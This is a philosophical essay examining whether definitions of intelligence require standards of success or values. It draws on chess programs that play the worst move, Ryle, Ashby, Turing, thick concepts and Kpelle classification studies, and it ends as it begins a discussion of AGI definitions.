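# Can intelligence be defined without values, and does it belong to individual agents?

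## What does it mean to say that a definition of intelligence presupposes values?

Intelligence is a general name for abilities such as learning, reasoning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of it, and most mention doing something well, such as adapting to new circumstances, profiting from experience or achieving goals. Doing something well requires a standard of success, a rule by which one outcome counts as better than another. Some writers infer that any definition of intelligence presupposes values. A separate dispute is about whether intelligence belongs to a single person, animal or machine, or to a larger system that also includes tools, other people and surroundings.

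A standard of success determines how a chess program uses a ranking of moves. Stockfish, a chess engine, can rank every legal move in a position from best to worst. Most people want the top move, but NikiTricky2's *Blunderbot* describes a program that plays the bottom one. WorstFish, a similar program on the chess site Lichess, has a profile that presents losing to it as a challenge.

At ordinary chess these programs are hopeless. Now suppose that a club keeps the board, the pieces and all the rules of movement, and changes only the result, so that the player who delivers checkmate loses. The same program becomes a very strong player. It runs the same code and picks the same move in any given position, and only the standard of success differs. (The established variant called losing chess will not do as an example, because it changes more than the result. According to the Chessprogramming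 wiki's *Losing Chess*, its international rules make captures compulsory and turn the king into an ordinary piece.)

### Agents, environments and measurers

An agent is a system that takes in information and acts. Its environment is everything outside it that responds to its actions. For the chess program, that means the board, the rules and the opponent. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) applies the same terms to a self-driving car, whose environment is the road network with its traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. Formal work reduces the agent to a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, and gives it a number called the reward that indicates how good an outcome is. The measurer is the person, group or procedure that sets the tasks, scores the results and weighs them. In the chess example, the measurer is the club.

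A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) gives the example of a fragile glass, which is ready to break when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. The paper defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. The word "successfully" matters because WorstFish is disposed to pick the bottom move in both games, but it is strongly disposed to succeed at the club and barely disposed to succeed anywhere else.

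Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, supply the mathematics for this. In their model an environment can pay negative rewards as well as positive ones. For any environment μ they define a mirror environment μ′, which sends the agent the same observations but flips the sign of every reward. For any agent π they define a mirror agent π′, which behaves as π would if it mistook punishments for rewards and rewards for punishments. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that π can expect in μ. They prove that

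V(π, μ′) = −V(π′, μ).

If a program always plays Stockfish's worst move, its moves don't depend on rewards, so it is its own mirror image, and π′ = π. Its expected score in the reversed game is therefore the negative of its expected score at chess. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a program that averages −0.9 at chess averages 0.9 when the club reverses the result.

The equation assumes that the opponent makes the same moves under both rules. But an opponent at the club would also be trying to lose, and Stockfish ranks moves on the assumption that the opponent is trying to win, so its lowest-ranked move won't always be the best one. The program is excellent against people who keep playing ordinary chess, but a specialist in the reversed game might well beat it.

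A definition that credits skill and ignores its direction still needs a standard, because its scale has to come from somewhere. Alexander and Hutter consider a person who gets every question wrong on a true-false IQ test, which is as hard as getting every question right and may be deliberate. They accept two measures as equally valid, one for performance and one for the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme. But the all-wrong paper looks remarkable only beside an answer key. On a hundred questions a guesser gets about fifty right, and without knowing which answers count as right, nobody could tell the guesser's paper from the all-wrong one.

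### Four things called "values"

People who argue about intelligence use "values" to mean different things, including the goal of a game, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

A definition of intelligence may mention a goal or a reward. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They observed that success and profit imply some objective, but they left the objective open because people's goals vary. Under their definition, even getting checkmated would qualify as a goal.

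A living thing also has needs, such as staying alive, whether or not anyone sets it a task. Classical decision theory treats what an agent knows and what it wants as independent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that in organisms the two evolved together, so that what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. WorstFish pursues a goal but has no such needs, so a goal does not have to come from a need. Needs alone would also be an odd standard of intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

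(Whether intelligence is itself good for anything is another matter. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) asks whether general intelligence helps a species to persist, and keeps this survival value apart from usefulness as a means and from moral worth. Someone could deny all three and still think that a definition of intelligence needs a standard of success.)

The measurer also chooses the tasks and their weights. Molina says that the measure of success depends on the task, and that even for one car journey it may include safety, comfort, fuel and tolls as well as travel time. Some organisations combine many AI tests into a single index, but Molina notes that there is no consensus on which tasks to include or how to weight them. These choices can decide the ranking. Suppose that Stockfish and the worst-move program each average 0.9 at their own game and −0.9 at the other. A measurer who gives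 ordinary chess three quarters of the weight scores Stockfish at 0.45 and the worst-move program at −0.45. Swapping the weights swaps the scores, and equal weights give both programs zero, even though the programs and the goals of the games stay the same.

Critics who call a definition value-laden usually mean that it presupposes moral or political values. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a critique of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, describes a trap called "Presuming Value-Neutrality", which is treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political, social or ethical considerations. It gives Legg and Hutter's proposal as an example. The charge may be correct, but including a reward in the definition does not prove it, since a reward can stand for anything, even losing at chess. A critic has to show where a social or ethical assumption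 enters the definition. Two likely places are the choice of tasks and the decision to rank people and machines on a single scale.

### Needing a standard and endorsing one

A definition of intelligence *needs* a standard if it can't be used to judge intelligence until someone supplies one. It *endorses* a standard if nobody can apply the definition without approving of that standard. Many arguments about values and intelligence depend on whether a definition that needs a standard must also endorse one.

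Franco's *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science* reconstructs a mid-twentieth-century debate in which philosophers of science drew a similar distinction. Carl Hempel separated the judgment that an action is good *for* reaching some goal from the judgment that the goal is good. One can restate the first judgment as a claim about what leads to what, without moral terms. Ernest Nagel gave the example of a scientist who calls a blood sample anaemic by comparing it with an assumed normal red cell count. The comparison requires a norm, but the scientist can make it without approving or disapproving of anything. Nagel called such verdicts characterising judgments and contrasted them with appraising judgments, which express approval or disapproval.

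The chess program shows that needing a standard does not imply endorsing one. Two sentences are true of it: that it is terrible if delivering checkmate wins, and that it is superb if delivering checkmate loses. Suppose that asserting such a sentence committed the speaker to approving of its standard. Then anyone who described the program fully would have to approve of delivering checkmate as the way to win and also as the way to lose. But a bystander who thinks both games a waste of an afternoon can assert both sentences without strain. So a definition can be useless until someone supplies a standard and still commit its users to none in particular. (The implication does hold in the other direction, because a definition that endorses a standard already has one.)

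Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, defends rewriting evaluative claims as conditional ones. "Higher income increases welfare" becomes "If welfare means X, then higher income increases welfare", which makes it harder for a later reader to apply the finding to some other idea of welfare. "This program is more intelligent than that one" can be rewritten the same way. Holroyd nevertheless agrees with the philosopher Anna Alexandrova that the rewriting does not free science from values, because somebody still has to choose X, and values enter into that choice. He imagines an economist studying social class and savings who assigns people to whatever class they say they belong to, partly because this measure is easy to use and partly out of respect for how people see themselves.

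That seems right, so the chess argument can show that the definition doesn't presuppose values, but not that a measurer who fills in the standard and publishes a ranking avoids them. How serious this is depends on how broadly one uses the word "value". Holroyd counts ease of measurement as a value that lies outside the pursuit of knowledge, and in that sense hardly any measurement would be value-free. A reader who reserves the word for moral and political commitments will want to know the measurer's reasons before agreeing that values were involved.

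A deeper objection is that some descriptions may entail approval or disapproval. Franco reports that Robert Alexander replied to Nagel in 1974 that separating describing from appraising assumes no description entails an appraisal. Ethical naturalists, who hold that facts can settle questions of value, reject that assumption. Philippa Foot's example was the word "rude". People who agree that an interruption caused offence by showing a lack of respect cannot then deny that it was rude, and to call it rude is to disapprove of it. Philosophers call "rude" a thick concept because it describes and evaluates at once. If "intelligent" works the same way, some descriptions of a performance will entail praise. This would be a problem for definitions that fix a particular standard. If a definition leaves the standard unspecified, the description is not yet complete enough to entail praise.

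### The bearer of intelligence

On a value-dependent account, intelligence exists only relative to some standard of success. This leaves open what has the intelligence. Whether a woman is tall for a jockey depends on the heights of other jockeys, but the height is hers. Similarly, a chess club, a passenger or a test designer can set the standard while the ability belongs to the agent alone. An individual-agent account holds that intelligence belongs to the agent in this way, and that the agent carries it from one setting to another.

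Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of goals, and the mathematical measure they build on this definition averages reward over an enormous range of environments. They allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They also describe intelligence as a property of an individual who interacts with an environment. They say that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas IBM's Deep Blue would be useless without a good deal of human help. Kasparov's ability carries over to the new game, but other people decide what counts as winning it.

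Barack and Jaegle agree that intelligence involves success at tasks, but they attribute it to the agent-in-context, meaning the agent together with whatever tools, people and surroundings it relies on for the task.

Value-free accounts are harder to find. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) proposes five conditions on a system's architecture. It concedes that the label "True Intelligence" is a term of approval and claims only that the conditions are non-evaluative. Accounts based on predictive ability rely on a standard of accuracy, though it is a purely intellectual one that depends only on whether forecasts match what happens. As Alexander and Hutter observe, an agent that mispredicts on purpose does worse by this standard than a blind guesser. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and finds the predictive one strong but unable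 to explain how predictions connect with behaviour and benefit. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, which plainly makes the account depend on a standard of success.

| | The individual agent is intelligent | A wider system is intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a standard of success** | Legg and Hutter: an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments | Barack and Jaegle: the disposition of an agent-in-context to perform tasks successfully |
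| **Needs no standard of success** | *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*: five conditions on a system's architecture | Intelligence as a mechanism with some of its parts outside the agent |

Barack and Jaegle raise the view in the bottom right-hand cell in order to reject it. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, and a defender of the view could let some of the parts lie outside the agent, in a notebook or a street plan. Barack and Jaegle reply that surroundings vary so much that no single structure is likely to fit every intelligent system. Values are a further difficulty, because the view belongs in the bottom row only if its defender can describe the phenomenon without appealing to success, and "finding the way to the museum" already implies success.

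## Is intelligence recognised only through activity that someone values?

People judge intelligence by what an agent does. An examiner reads the answers, a chess player studies the opponent's moves, and a biologist watches a crow work a latch. Descriptions of such activity usually imply success ("solved it", "found the way"), which suggests an argument that values come in wherever anyone recognises intelligence:

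1. We attribute intelligence to an agent on the evidence of its activity.
2. Activity is evidence of intelligence only if it counts as doing something well.
3. Doing something well requires a standard of success.
4. So we recognise intelligence only through activity that someone values.

A bolder claim often follows, that intelligence *consists* only in such activity. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, the mathematician Alan Turing and the cyberneticians W. Ross Ashby and Gordon Pask each supply part of the case, though none of them put it in this form. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.)

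### Performing well

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) argues against the idea that an intelligent action is two events, a private act of thinking and then a movement that carries out the result. If an action were intelligent only because intelligent thinking came before it, that thinking would need earlier intelligent thinking, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that someone who acts intelligently does one thing in a particular way. A clown who trips on purpose may move just as a clumsy person does. The audience applauds the skilful tripping, and there is no second performance behind it.

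For Ryle, saying that people know how to play chess or tell jokes partly means that they tend to do it well. But he denied that success is enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a drilled circus seal gets its tricks right, yet nobody calls them intelligent for it. An intelligent performer also applies standards to the performance, notices slips and corrects them. A single success also proves little. To judge whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck, spectators would look at his other shots and listen to the advice he gives his neighbour.

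Failures can also be evidence of intelligence. Some children subtract by always taking the smaller digit from the larger, so that 52 − 17 comes out as 45. A teacher who spots the pattern learns that the child has worked out a rule and is applying it carefully, so the answers, though wrong, meet another standard, consistency.

A defender of the argument can always find another standard like this, which is a weakness as well as a strength. If any standard will do, every regular process does something well, and a dropped stone counts as good at falling. To exclude the stone, the defender has to restrict which standards count, and the four steps provide no such restriction.

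### Standards that nobody need care about

The best support for the claim that doing well requires a standard comes from Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). Ashby argued that no organisation of a system, meaning the way its parts affect one another, is good in an absolute sense. Even memory helps a brain only where the future resembles the past. He gave the example of a sewer rat that people try to poison by putting down wholesome food for three days and poison on the fourth. A rat that remembers the first three days eats its fill on the fourth and dies, while a rat with no memory is as wary as it was on the first day, takes only a nibble and lives.

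Ashby took the same view of intelligence in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), where he wrote that the processes peculiar to living brains are in themselves neither intelligent nor stupid. He counted as intelligent those that pursue goals and show "appropriate selection". The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, offers the examples of giving the correct answer on a test, choosing a successful course of action, and saying the right thing at the right moment to the right person. Without the words "correct", "successful" and "right", these would no longer be examples of appropriate selection.

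A system can have a standard of success without anyone valuing the outcome. Ashby's homeostat, a machine built to model how organisms adapt, had a few essential variables that had to stay within a safe range. Jeffrey Goldstein explains in his introduction to a reprint of Ashby's paper that when a change in the surroundings pushed the variables out of range, a higher level of the machine reset the lower level's connections at random. If the new arrangement worked, the homeostat survived; otherwise it expired. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, comments that changing a system from bad to good implies that whatever makes the change has a sense of better and worse. "Sense" seems too strong here. The homeostat has a permitted range and a way of shuffling its connections, and an engineer could write down its standard of success as a pair of numbers without caring whether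 the machine meets it.

So the conclusion of the argument goes beyond its premises. Since needing a standard does not imply endorsing one, they support only a weaker conclusion: we recognise intelligence only by judging activity against some standard. (Whether a system can have a goal apart from an observer who attributes one to it, a question that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have both taken up, is a separate matter.)

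### Turing's observer

Turing argued that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He made this argument in "Intelligence as an emotional concept", the last section of *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. If we can explain and predict something's behaviour, or if we see little plan in it, he wrote, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". He then described an experiment in which a rather poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out moves by following written rules. The first player may find it hard to tell which opponent they are facing.

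Turing's work only loosely fits the view that we recognise intelligence through activity we value. His chess player has to say which opponent is human, and neither opponent needs to play well. The same is true of the better-known game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), where an interrogator tries to tell a human from a computer by putting typed questions to both. Perfect arithmetic would give the computer away, so Turing suggested that it should make some deliberate mistakes. In the 1948 report, an observer stops seeing intelligence in a machine after learning how it works, though the machine may play just as well as before.

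Turing does rely on approval when he discusses machines that learn. He said that if a machine did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that it had originated something. "Interesting" is a word of praise, and it rules out behaviour that is merely odd.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has built a theory of intelligence from these remarks. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), she reads "emotional concept" as Turing's own term for what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. Such a concept applies to a thing partly because of how suitable observers respond to it, as some philosophers believe about colour and beauty. On her reading, Turing's criterion is that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. "Unrestricted"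 means that the interrogator can raise almost any topic, and "average" excludes experts on machines.

Other scholars read Turing differently. Peter Millican takes him to be warning against prejudice when we judge machines. Shlomo Danziger thinks that for Turing a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as intelligent, and that success in the game would only help bring about that perception. Proudfoot replies by pointing out that Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

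Even if Proudfoot is right about Turing, her criterion gives limited support to the view that intelligence exists only where someone recognises it. The criterion states a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail his test, which Proudfoot treats as an important feature of his view, so a machine might be intelligent even if no interrogator ever responds to it in the required way. She also draws a stronger conclusion, that no property of a machine taken by itself, including its computations, is enough for thinking. She bases this on the sentence from 1948, but that sentence is about what leads us to *regard* something as intelligent. A jury's state of mind also affects whether it regards a defendant as guilty, but not whether the defendant committed the crime. Proudfoot's conclusion requires the further premise that being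 regarded as intelligent by the right observers is part of what makes a thing intelligent. She argues that Turing held this, because it would explain why he could replace "Can machines think?" with a question about success in a game. That is evidence about Turing's opinion, and someone could accept it and still think he was mistaken.

In an introduction for Nicholas Negroponte's *Soft Architecture Machines* (1975), Gordon Pask proposed that an external observer ascribes intelligence to a conversation if, and only if, the dialogue manifests understanding. In his conversation theory, participants show that they understand a topic by explaining it and reconstructing how they reached the explanation, so ascribing intelligence depends on a standard of success. The participants need not be separate organisms. A 2026 conference abstract, *Cybernetician Gordon Pask and His Conversation Theory & Interaction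 of Actor's Theory*, describes his distinction between "mechanical individuals", often a human body and brain, and "psychological individuals", which one or more mechanical individuals can embody. Pask's condition is necessary and sufficient for ascribing intelligence, but that does not make it a definition of intelligence, because regarding something as intelligent is different from its being intelligent.

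### From how we recognise it to what it is

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* lists three accounts of how success in Turing's game relates to thinking. They differ over whether how we recognise thinking determines what thinking is. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive account, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence account, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as a thinker. The inductive account shows that one can accept everything in the argument about recognition and still deny that intelligence consists in what we recognise it by.

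Temperature is a useful comparison because it is distinct from the signs people have used to judge it, first the feeling of warmth and later the height of a column of mercury. Butter will melt in a hot kitchen with no person or thermometer in it. We have good reason to draw this distinction, because thermometers that work in different ways, such as by the expansion of a gas or the electrical resistance of a wire, give closely matching readings. Temperature also explains events that nobody measures, such as which way heat flows between two bodies in contact.

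If intelligence consisted only in valued activity, it would be like fame. Fame depends only on who knows of whom, so nobody can be famous in secret. Likewise, two agents with the same record of valued activity would be equally intelligent, whatever went on inside them, and an agent with no such record would have no intelligence.

A well-known thought experiment challenges the requirement about equal records. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine whose programmers had written down in advance a sensible reply for every possible course of an hour's conversation. The machine only looks up the next line. Its record would match that of a bright person, but Block thought that the intelligence on display belonged entirely to the programmers. Turing discussed a similar possibility in a 1952 broadcast with the mathematician Max Newman, who remarked that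 a computer that chose its chess moves by analysing every possible variation would need thousands of millions of years. Proudfoot puts "in the actual world" into the criterion to exclude machines that are only logically possible. That is reasonable for a test that engineers will apply to real computers, but it doesn't protect a claim about what intelligence *is*, because a machine too large to exist can still be a counterexample to that claim. A behaviourist could reply that Block's machine would be intelligent.

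Fame also comes and goes with public opinion. Turing predicted that when a machine did something previously reserved for people, they would call its method "really rather base" and refuse to call it thinking. If intelligence consisted in recognition, a program could lose its intelligence overnight because a magazine had explained how it worked, even though its code had not changed. It seems very strange that intelligence could be lost this way, as fame often is.

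Information processing might play the part for intelligence that the motion of molecules plays for temperature. Ashby argued that people and machines can do better than chance at selecting appropriately only by using information they have received and processed. Their capacity to receive and process information therefore sets an upper limit on their intelligence, whatever any observer thinks. But a limit on intelligence isn't the same as intelligence. WorstFish, for example, processes plenty of information about a chess position and then chooses a terrible move.

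The comparison with temperature breaks down here, in a way that favours the view that intelligence depends on a standard. A cup of tea at 60 degrees is not doing better than one at 40, whereas a standard may be part of intelligence itself and not just part of how we detect it. So the thermometer example shows a gap in the inference, but it doesn't show that intelligence is as free of standards as temperature is.

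### A paralysed thinker and an unattended chess computer

In 1995 the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby had a stroke that left him almost completely paralysed. He composed a memoir in his head and dictated it by blinking his left eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. If that eyelid had also failed, he could still have composed the same sentences, chosen the same words and rejected the same bad drafts, but nobody would have known. Defining intelligence as outward activity would imply that he had no intelligence in that state.

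One reply is that thinking is itself an activity, so an author who composes silently is still active. One of Ashby's aphorisms, published by the Cybernetics Society, is "To think is to act--inside the brain", and Ryle likewise held that people can do sums well or badly in their heads as they can on paper. But the argument began from activity as evidence that an observer can judge, and silent composition is evidence only to the person doing it. The reply therefore uses "activity" in a sense that includes private thought when it says what intelligence is, while the premise about recognition used the word for something others can observe.

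Brain scanning can sometimes detect understanding that a patient's behaviour doesn't show. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her house, and her scans showed patterns like those of healthy volunteers given the same instructions. The researchers still relied on activity that met a standard, since they took the patterns as a sign that she had understood and complied. But she was very likely able to understand the instructions before she was scanned.

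The other case concerns IBM's Deep Blue, which depended on a human operator to move its pieces. If the operator walks out mid-game, the computer still finds a strong move and displays it, but nobody moves the piece and the clock runs out. Judged by the result, the computer has played badly. This is easy to explain in the formal terms of agents and environments, where the displayed move is the agent's action and the operator is part of the environment, which has stopped responding properly. If someone also unplugs the screen, the computer still calculates, and one could say that it acts inside its processors as Bauby acted inside his brain.

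If someone then cuts the power, there is no relevant activity in any sense. Yet the engineers will say, reasonably, that this is a strong chess computer that is switched off. People say similar things about a grandmaster in dreamless sleep. Even the broadest definition of activity won't cover these cases.

### Abilities that nobody is using

The natural answer is to treat intelligence as a disposition, as Ryle did and as Barack and Jaegle do. Intelligence is then a readiness for activity that meets a standard. A disposition can exist without being exercised, so a sleeping grandmaster or a computer without power can still be intelligent.

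The paralysed thinker needs a little more explanation, because he wouldn't answer if someone asked him a question. Philosophers call this masking. A glass packed in thick foam is still fragile, even though the foam keeps it from breaking when it falls. To understand a masked disposition, we imagine what would happen if the mask were removed and the thing itself stayed the same. For the computer, this means adding a robot arm, and for the silent author, a working voice. These changes need a limit, since a brick would also play good chess if someone hollowed it out and put a computer inside. Roughly, one may repair the connection between the agent and the world but not change whatever does the choosing. That line is much harder to draw for someone who thinks with the help of a notebook.

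This answer preserves the role of the standard, since WorstFish's readiness to pick the bottom move still counts as skill only at the club. But the argument from recognition still fails. The grandmaster has the ability all night while nobody recognises it, so we can't infer what the ability is from how we find out about it. Similarly, people usually learn that a glass is fragile from a breakage, and they usually regret the breakage, but being regrettable is not part of being fragile.

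Someone who thinks the definition of intelligence should include a standard therefore needs a different reason, and Ryle's account of dispositions contains one. Fragile glasses all show their fragility in much the same way, by breaking. A clever person may show intelligence in a chess move, a well-timed joke or a repair to a tractor, which have almost nothing in common as physical movements. They seem to be united by the fact that each one works. Anyone who wants to define intelligence without a standard of success has to find something else that these actions share, presumably in whatever produces them.

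## Is "intelligent" a term of praise as well as a description?

The common feature of a clever chess move, a clever joke and a clever tractor repair may be that people admire them. In that case "intelligent" is a thick term like "rude", and anyone who calls a person or a machine intelligent is giving praise as well as a description.

Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick concepts with thin ones such as good, bad and right, which evaluate but describe very little. Someone who calls an act selfish criticises it and also describes it as putting one's own interests ahead of other people's, which is not true of many bad acts.

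If "intelligent" is thick in this way, it expresses approval as well as requiring a standard of success. A bystander at the chess club could say which program was better at which game without caring about either. Calling a man selfish while staying neutral about him is much harder, and the dispute over thick concepts is largely about how hard it is and why.

### Separating the praise from the description

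On one view, "selfish" means something like "puts oneself first, and is bad for doing so", which combines a description with a separable evaluation. On the rival view, the two cannot be pulled apart, and no such paraphrase is possible.

John McDowell gave the best-known argument for fusion. It concerns an outsider who cannot imagine the sexual morality of a community that uses the word "lewd". If "lewd" were a neutral description with some disapproval added, the outsider could learn the description and then apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought the outsider would fail, because only someone who understands the disapproval can see what unites the cases.

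Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word's meaning can be distinct even if an outsider can't apply the word correctly. On their analysis, a courageous act is one that accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than the harm, and is good for that reason. An outsider who doesn't know which goals the community thinks good will misapply "courageous", even though the two parts of its meaning are separate.

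McDowell's argument has some force for intelligence. A visitor who cannot see why a joke is funny cannot tell the clever jokes from the feeble ones. But the visitor fails because they do not understand the standard. An anthropologist who found all the jokes cruel could still learn to pick out the clever ones without approving of any of them.

Pekka Väyrynen defends a third view, on which the evaluation is not part of a thick word's meaning at all. Speakers convey it when they use the word, because everyone knows that people who use it mostly share a certain attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two kinds of evidence. People who reject the morality behind "chaste" do not like to say that Isolde is chaste, but they also do not like to ask whether she is. A question asserts nothing, so if the approval were simply part of what the sentence asserts, the question should be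 harmless. Speakers can also set the approval aside, for example by saying that Isolde is chaste whether or not that is a good thing. (Brent Kyle has an answer to the first point. Someone who thinks that nobody is good for being chaste may conclude that nobody is chaste, and then the question is a silly one to ask.)

"Intelligent" does well on the second test. "Whether or not it's a good thing, the fraudster is intelligent" is an ordinary sentence, and a detective might well say "unfortunately, he's intelligent". Flatly denying the praise, as in "she's intelligent, and not good in any way for it", sounds odder. But Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter found in surveys that speakers can cancel the praise in words like "friendly" more easily than the blame in words like "rude", and "intelligent" is more like "friendly" in this respect.

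R. M. Hare suggested asking which part of a word's meaning, the praise or the description, speakers could change and still be understood. If a headmaster started using "intelligent" as a complaint, his staff would soon understand him. If he used it for pupils who never learned anything or worked anything out, they would think he had the wrong word. So speakers seem able to drop the praise fairly easily while keeping the description. But the description still includes a standard of success, because to learn something or work it out is to succeed. The detective thinks the fraudster is good at something and wishes he weren't, much as one can call a knife good without approving of what its owner does with it.

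### The case that intelligence is thick

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that tests of machine learning systems have inherited the ethical problems of IQ tests. They build on a 2002 essay by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson about value judgements in science. On their account, "intelligence" is a term of praise that is also meant to report facts about people's abilities. Ethical values therefore help determine which abilities count as intelligence, which is why definitions differ between cultures and experts within one culture disagree. They compare intelligence with health, which the World Health Organization defines as complete physical, mental and social well-being.

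Disagreement among experts is weak evidence that "intelligent" is a term of praise. Astronomers argued for years about what a planet is before voting in 2006 for a definition that excluded Pluto, and hardly anyone thought the dispute was about ethics.

The way researchers defend their tests is better evidence. They point out that IQ scores predict health, schooling and careers, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li observe that those outcomes matter because people value them. Following Anderson, the two also argue that a test can make its own predictions come true. If a school gives low scorers fewer resources, those pupils will probably do worse on later tests, and the first test will seem to have measured something deep.

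These are good reasons to think that values shape intelligence tests, but they would apply even if the word "intelligence" carried no praise. Doctors measure blood pressure because it predicts strokes, which people want to avoid, but "140 over 90" is still a plain description.

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that people used claims about intelligence to justify the rule of men over women, of colonisers over the colonised and of one supposed race over another, and that the concept still carries this legacy in debates about AI. Anderson thinks a case can be made that even the technical dispute over whether there is one general mental ability was partly about whether there is a single social hierarchy.

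This history explains why people care so much about who gets called intelligent. It doesn't show that praise is part of the concept, because a purely descriptive property can also qualify someone for power. For four centuries, an English countryman needed land worth forty shillings a year to vote for a member of Parliament, yet "owns land worth forty shillings a year" remained a purely descriptive phrase. Owning the land mattered because of a further belief that such men ought to choose the government. Someone who accepts Cave's history could say that intelligence likewise matters because of a further belief, that intelligent people ought to rule, and reject that belief.

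The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, think the word "intelligent" describes much less. They regard intelligence as a label that people apply to a mix of separate traits, which have in common only that they helped human ancestors to thrive. One of their examples is the Californian ground squirrel, which chews up shed rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur to hide its scent. This impresses people, but they are not impressed when the same squirrel freezes in front of a car, although both are fixed habits that usually keep squirrels alive.

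That is a fair point about how people apply the label. But Desmond and Haslam also discuss jumping spiders that plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it when the prey is out of sight, and they say that discovering this did not change what the spiders had been doing. The spiders were planning before anyone admired them for it, so a biologist can study the planning without deciding whether it deserves praise. There may, however, be no reason other than human interests to group planning, tool use and conversation under one heading.

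### How would a fool do it?

Writers often cite a story about Kpelle rice farmers in Liberia as evidence that cultures disagree about what is intelligent. The psychologist Joseph Glick told it in a 1975 review chapter. Researchers gave the farmers twenty familiar objects from four categories, such as foods and tools, and asked them to group the things that belonged together. The researchers expected four piles, but the farmers made ten pairs. They put the knife with the orange because the knife cuts it, and the potato with the hoe. They often remarked that this was how a wise man would do it. When an exasperated experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, the farmers made four neat piles, with the foods in one and the tools in another.

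Glick had first-hand knowledge, since he co-wrote the main report of the research, *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971). The story may well be true, but he told it as an anecdote, not as an experimental result. He did not say how many farmers heard the question about the fool, or whether any of them answered differently. Robert Sternberg's popular retelling credits the 1971 book and has a single farmer answering.

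Part of it has independent support. The traditional adults whom Cole and colleagues studied were mostly farmers who could not read and knew a few words of market English. In early memory experiments, Kpelle participants did not group objects by category as the researchers had expected, so the researchers wondered whether they had misunderstood the local categories. To find out, John Kellemu, who had grown up in a Kpelle town, asked elders questions of the form "a banana is a what?" and charted the kinds of things they named. Some items appeared in two places, such as the banana, which is a town thing because it is food and a forest thing because it grows on a tree. A second method, recording which nouns people would accept in various sentences, produced broadly the same classes.

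The Kpelle therefore had categories like "food", and the farmers could probably have made the four piles whenever they liked. The claim that they thought it *foolish* to do so rests on Glick's anecdote.

Schooling may strongly affect which way of sorting comes naturally. Cole and Scribner (1974), in *Culture and Thought*, describe Kpelle children learning to classify cards by colour, number or form. Children who had not been to school learned more slowly than those who had, and the younger ones may have been memorising which cards the experimenter called correct, without looking for a rule such as "it's the red ones". An intelligence test that rewards sorting by an abstract feature may partly reward having been taught to do it.

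Cole and colleagues also had the impression that the Kpelle reserved "clever" for social life. People called a farmer hard-working or lazy and attributed his success to effort. They called a man clever if he managed his neighbours well and made careful use of wealth, age and knowledge. The researchers said they had examples of this but no systematic data.

Suppose that all of this is right. The farmers and the psychologists then applied different standards to the same twenty objects, and each standard has some merit. Someone packing for a day in the fields wants the knife with the orange, while a shopkeeper wants the knives together. This supports the view that judging someone intelligent requires a standard, but it is weaker evidence about whether "intelligent" is a term of praise. Glick's farmers spoke of a *wise* man. A wise man in Liberia and a high scorer in America may be different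 things, both admired, in which case the farmers and the psychologists were using different concepts rather than disagreeing about one.

### Values in definitions of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that AGI is a thick concept too, and that every definition of it depends on somebody's view of what is worth doing. They examine the main definitions to find where they rely on such views.

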